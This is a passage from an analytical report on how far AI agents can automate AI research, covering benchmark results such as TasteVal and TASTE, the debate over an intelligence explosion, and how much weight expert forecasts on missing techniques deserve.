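OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work. Their experiments per person had reached a record, though OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene at least once.

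OpenAI's November follow-up reported that in October agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the complicated code that runs finished models. Some researchers were using $23,000 of agent time a day. The percentages are approximate because, in the September data, an AI classifier judged success and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI also has an interest in showing progress, though it publishes weak results along with strong ones.

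Independent evidence also supports this. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a study of the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Contributors added very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% one year later.

These figures measure how much work agents do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures whether they choose experiments well, which is closer to the search for a technique. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended problem typical of AI research. The model designs one experiment after another, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts for the same tasks and kept the best attempt at each.

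The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less experimental compute, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The likely range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is ahead, but by an uncertain amount. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, which suggests that models are reaching good results much sooner but their final results aren't getting much better.

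TasteVal gives every researcher the problem and a score to improve. Choosing the problem is a different skill, and the evidence that models have it is weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the team estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. Similarly, OpenAI reports that its staff still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write.

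Nobody has yet measured the ability that matters most for reading C, which is finding a new way of learning. OpenAI's breakdown of agent use sorts the work by type, such as writing research code, giving technical help or monitoring runs, but does not show whether any of it produced a new method. This gap may matter less than it seems, because Continual-ARC already scores how well a system keeps a skill, and BabyLM scores how well it learns grammar from about as much text as a child encounters. The models in TasteVal do well on problems that have a score, and the developers of NanoGPT Slowrun needed only weeks to make training ten times as data-efficient. If the missing technique is a combination of known parts that an experiment can recognise, agents with enough chips have a good chance of finding it. If it needs a new idea about what to measure, there is little evidence on whether they could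 find it.

Researchers also disagree about how much such a search could speed itself up. Economists of AI describe this with a number *r*. When the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>. If *r* is above 1, each improvement adds enough research capacity to produce a larger one next time, and progress accelerates without new chips, whereas below 1 it fades. Published estimates lie on both sides of 1. Ho points out that his higher estimate of the rate of progress would raise them, but that they attribute to research effort gains that came from scaling up training. He leans towards thinking that compute is a strong limit, and gives about a 15% chance of a hundred-thousandfold software gain in one year.

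An intelligence explosion may face other limits too. Phil Trammell argued for Epoch AI in July 2026 that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the explosion but not stop it. These arguments concern the speed of an explosion. Finding one better learning technique requires much less, so reading C could be false even if all these limits are real.

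### What researchers expect

The largest recent poll on reading B comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. For a March 2025 report, its panel on the future of AI research asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". About two thirds of the respondents worked at universities, and just over half lived in North America.

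The question is vague because people disagree about what counts as AGI and what counts as "current approaches". Someone who answered "unlikely" in early 2025 could feel vindicated by the progress since if they regard reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning as a new approach, but would feel refuted if they regard it as more of the same. The respondents also answered before almost all of the results on unfamiliar tasks and open mathematical problems, and nobody asked them whether compute would help to find what was missing.

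Several prominent researchers agree with the majority. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an "age of research", this time with big computers. He thought models generalise dramatically worse than people. Yann LeCun has argued for years that scaling up language models will not lead to human-level AI, and left Meta to build systems that learn how the physical world works. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives about even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing.

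Financial interests influence these views. Sutskever, LeCun and Sutton all run companies whose value depends on the need for a new technique, while firms with the largest data centres gain if scale is enough. Hassabis's even odds are more informative because he has some of the world's largest computers and still doesn't assume they will be enough.

Patel, by contrast, shortened his timeline. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In his November essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. This forecast is compatible with his June argument that machines need vastly more data than people. A system could learn very inefficiently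 and still do excellent research on learning, in which case B would be true and C false.

Ege Erdil, who worked on both the Chinchilla replication and Ho's 2024 study, expects a longer wait. In a debate later that month, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Past forecasts give some idea of how much weight to put on such dates. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecast, among the bolder ones, was that models would solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems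 by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

That is a good reason to discount confident scepticism about what machines will soon be able to do, including the scepticism in the AAAI survey if its respondents meant performance. But eighteen months is a short period, and progress was very fast during it, so the same forecasters might look too bold after a slowdown. Todd scored predictions about things like revenue and test results, but nobody has scored predictions about how many examples a machine needs or whether it keeps what it learns.

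Opinions are therefore weak evidence about whether a technique is missing, and even weaker evidence about when someone will find it. They are most useful when researchers say what would change their minds, as Gopnik did, or publicly change them and explain why. Patel's reason was a result that anyone can check, but it concerned what machines can do in mathematics, not how they learn.
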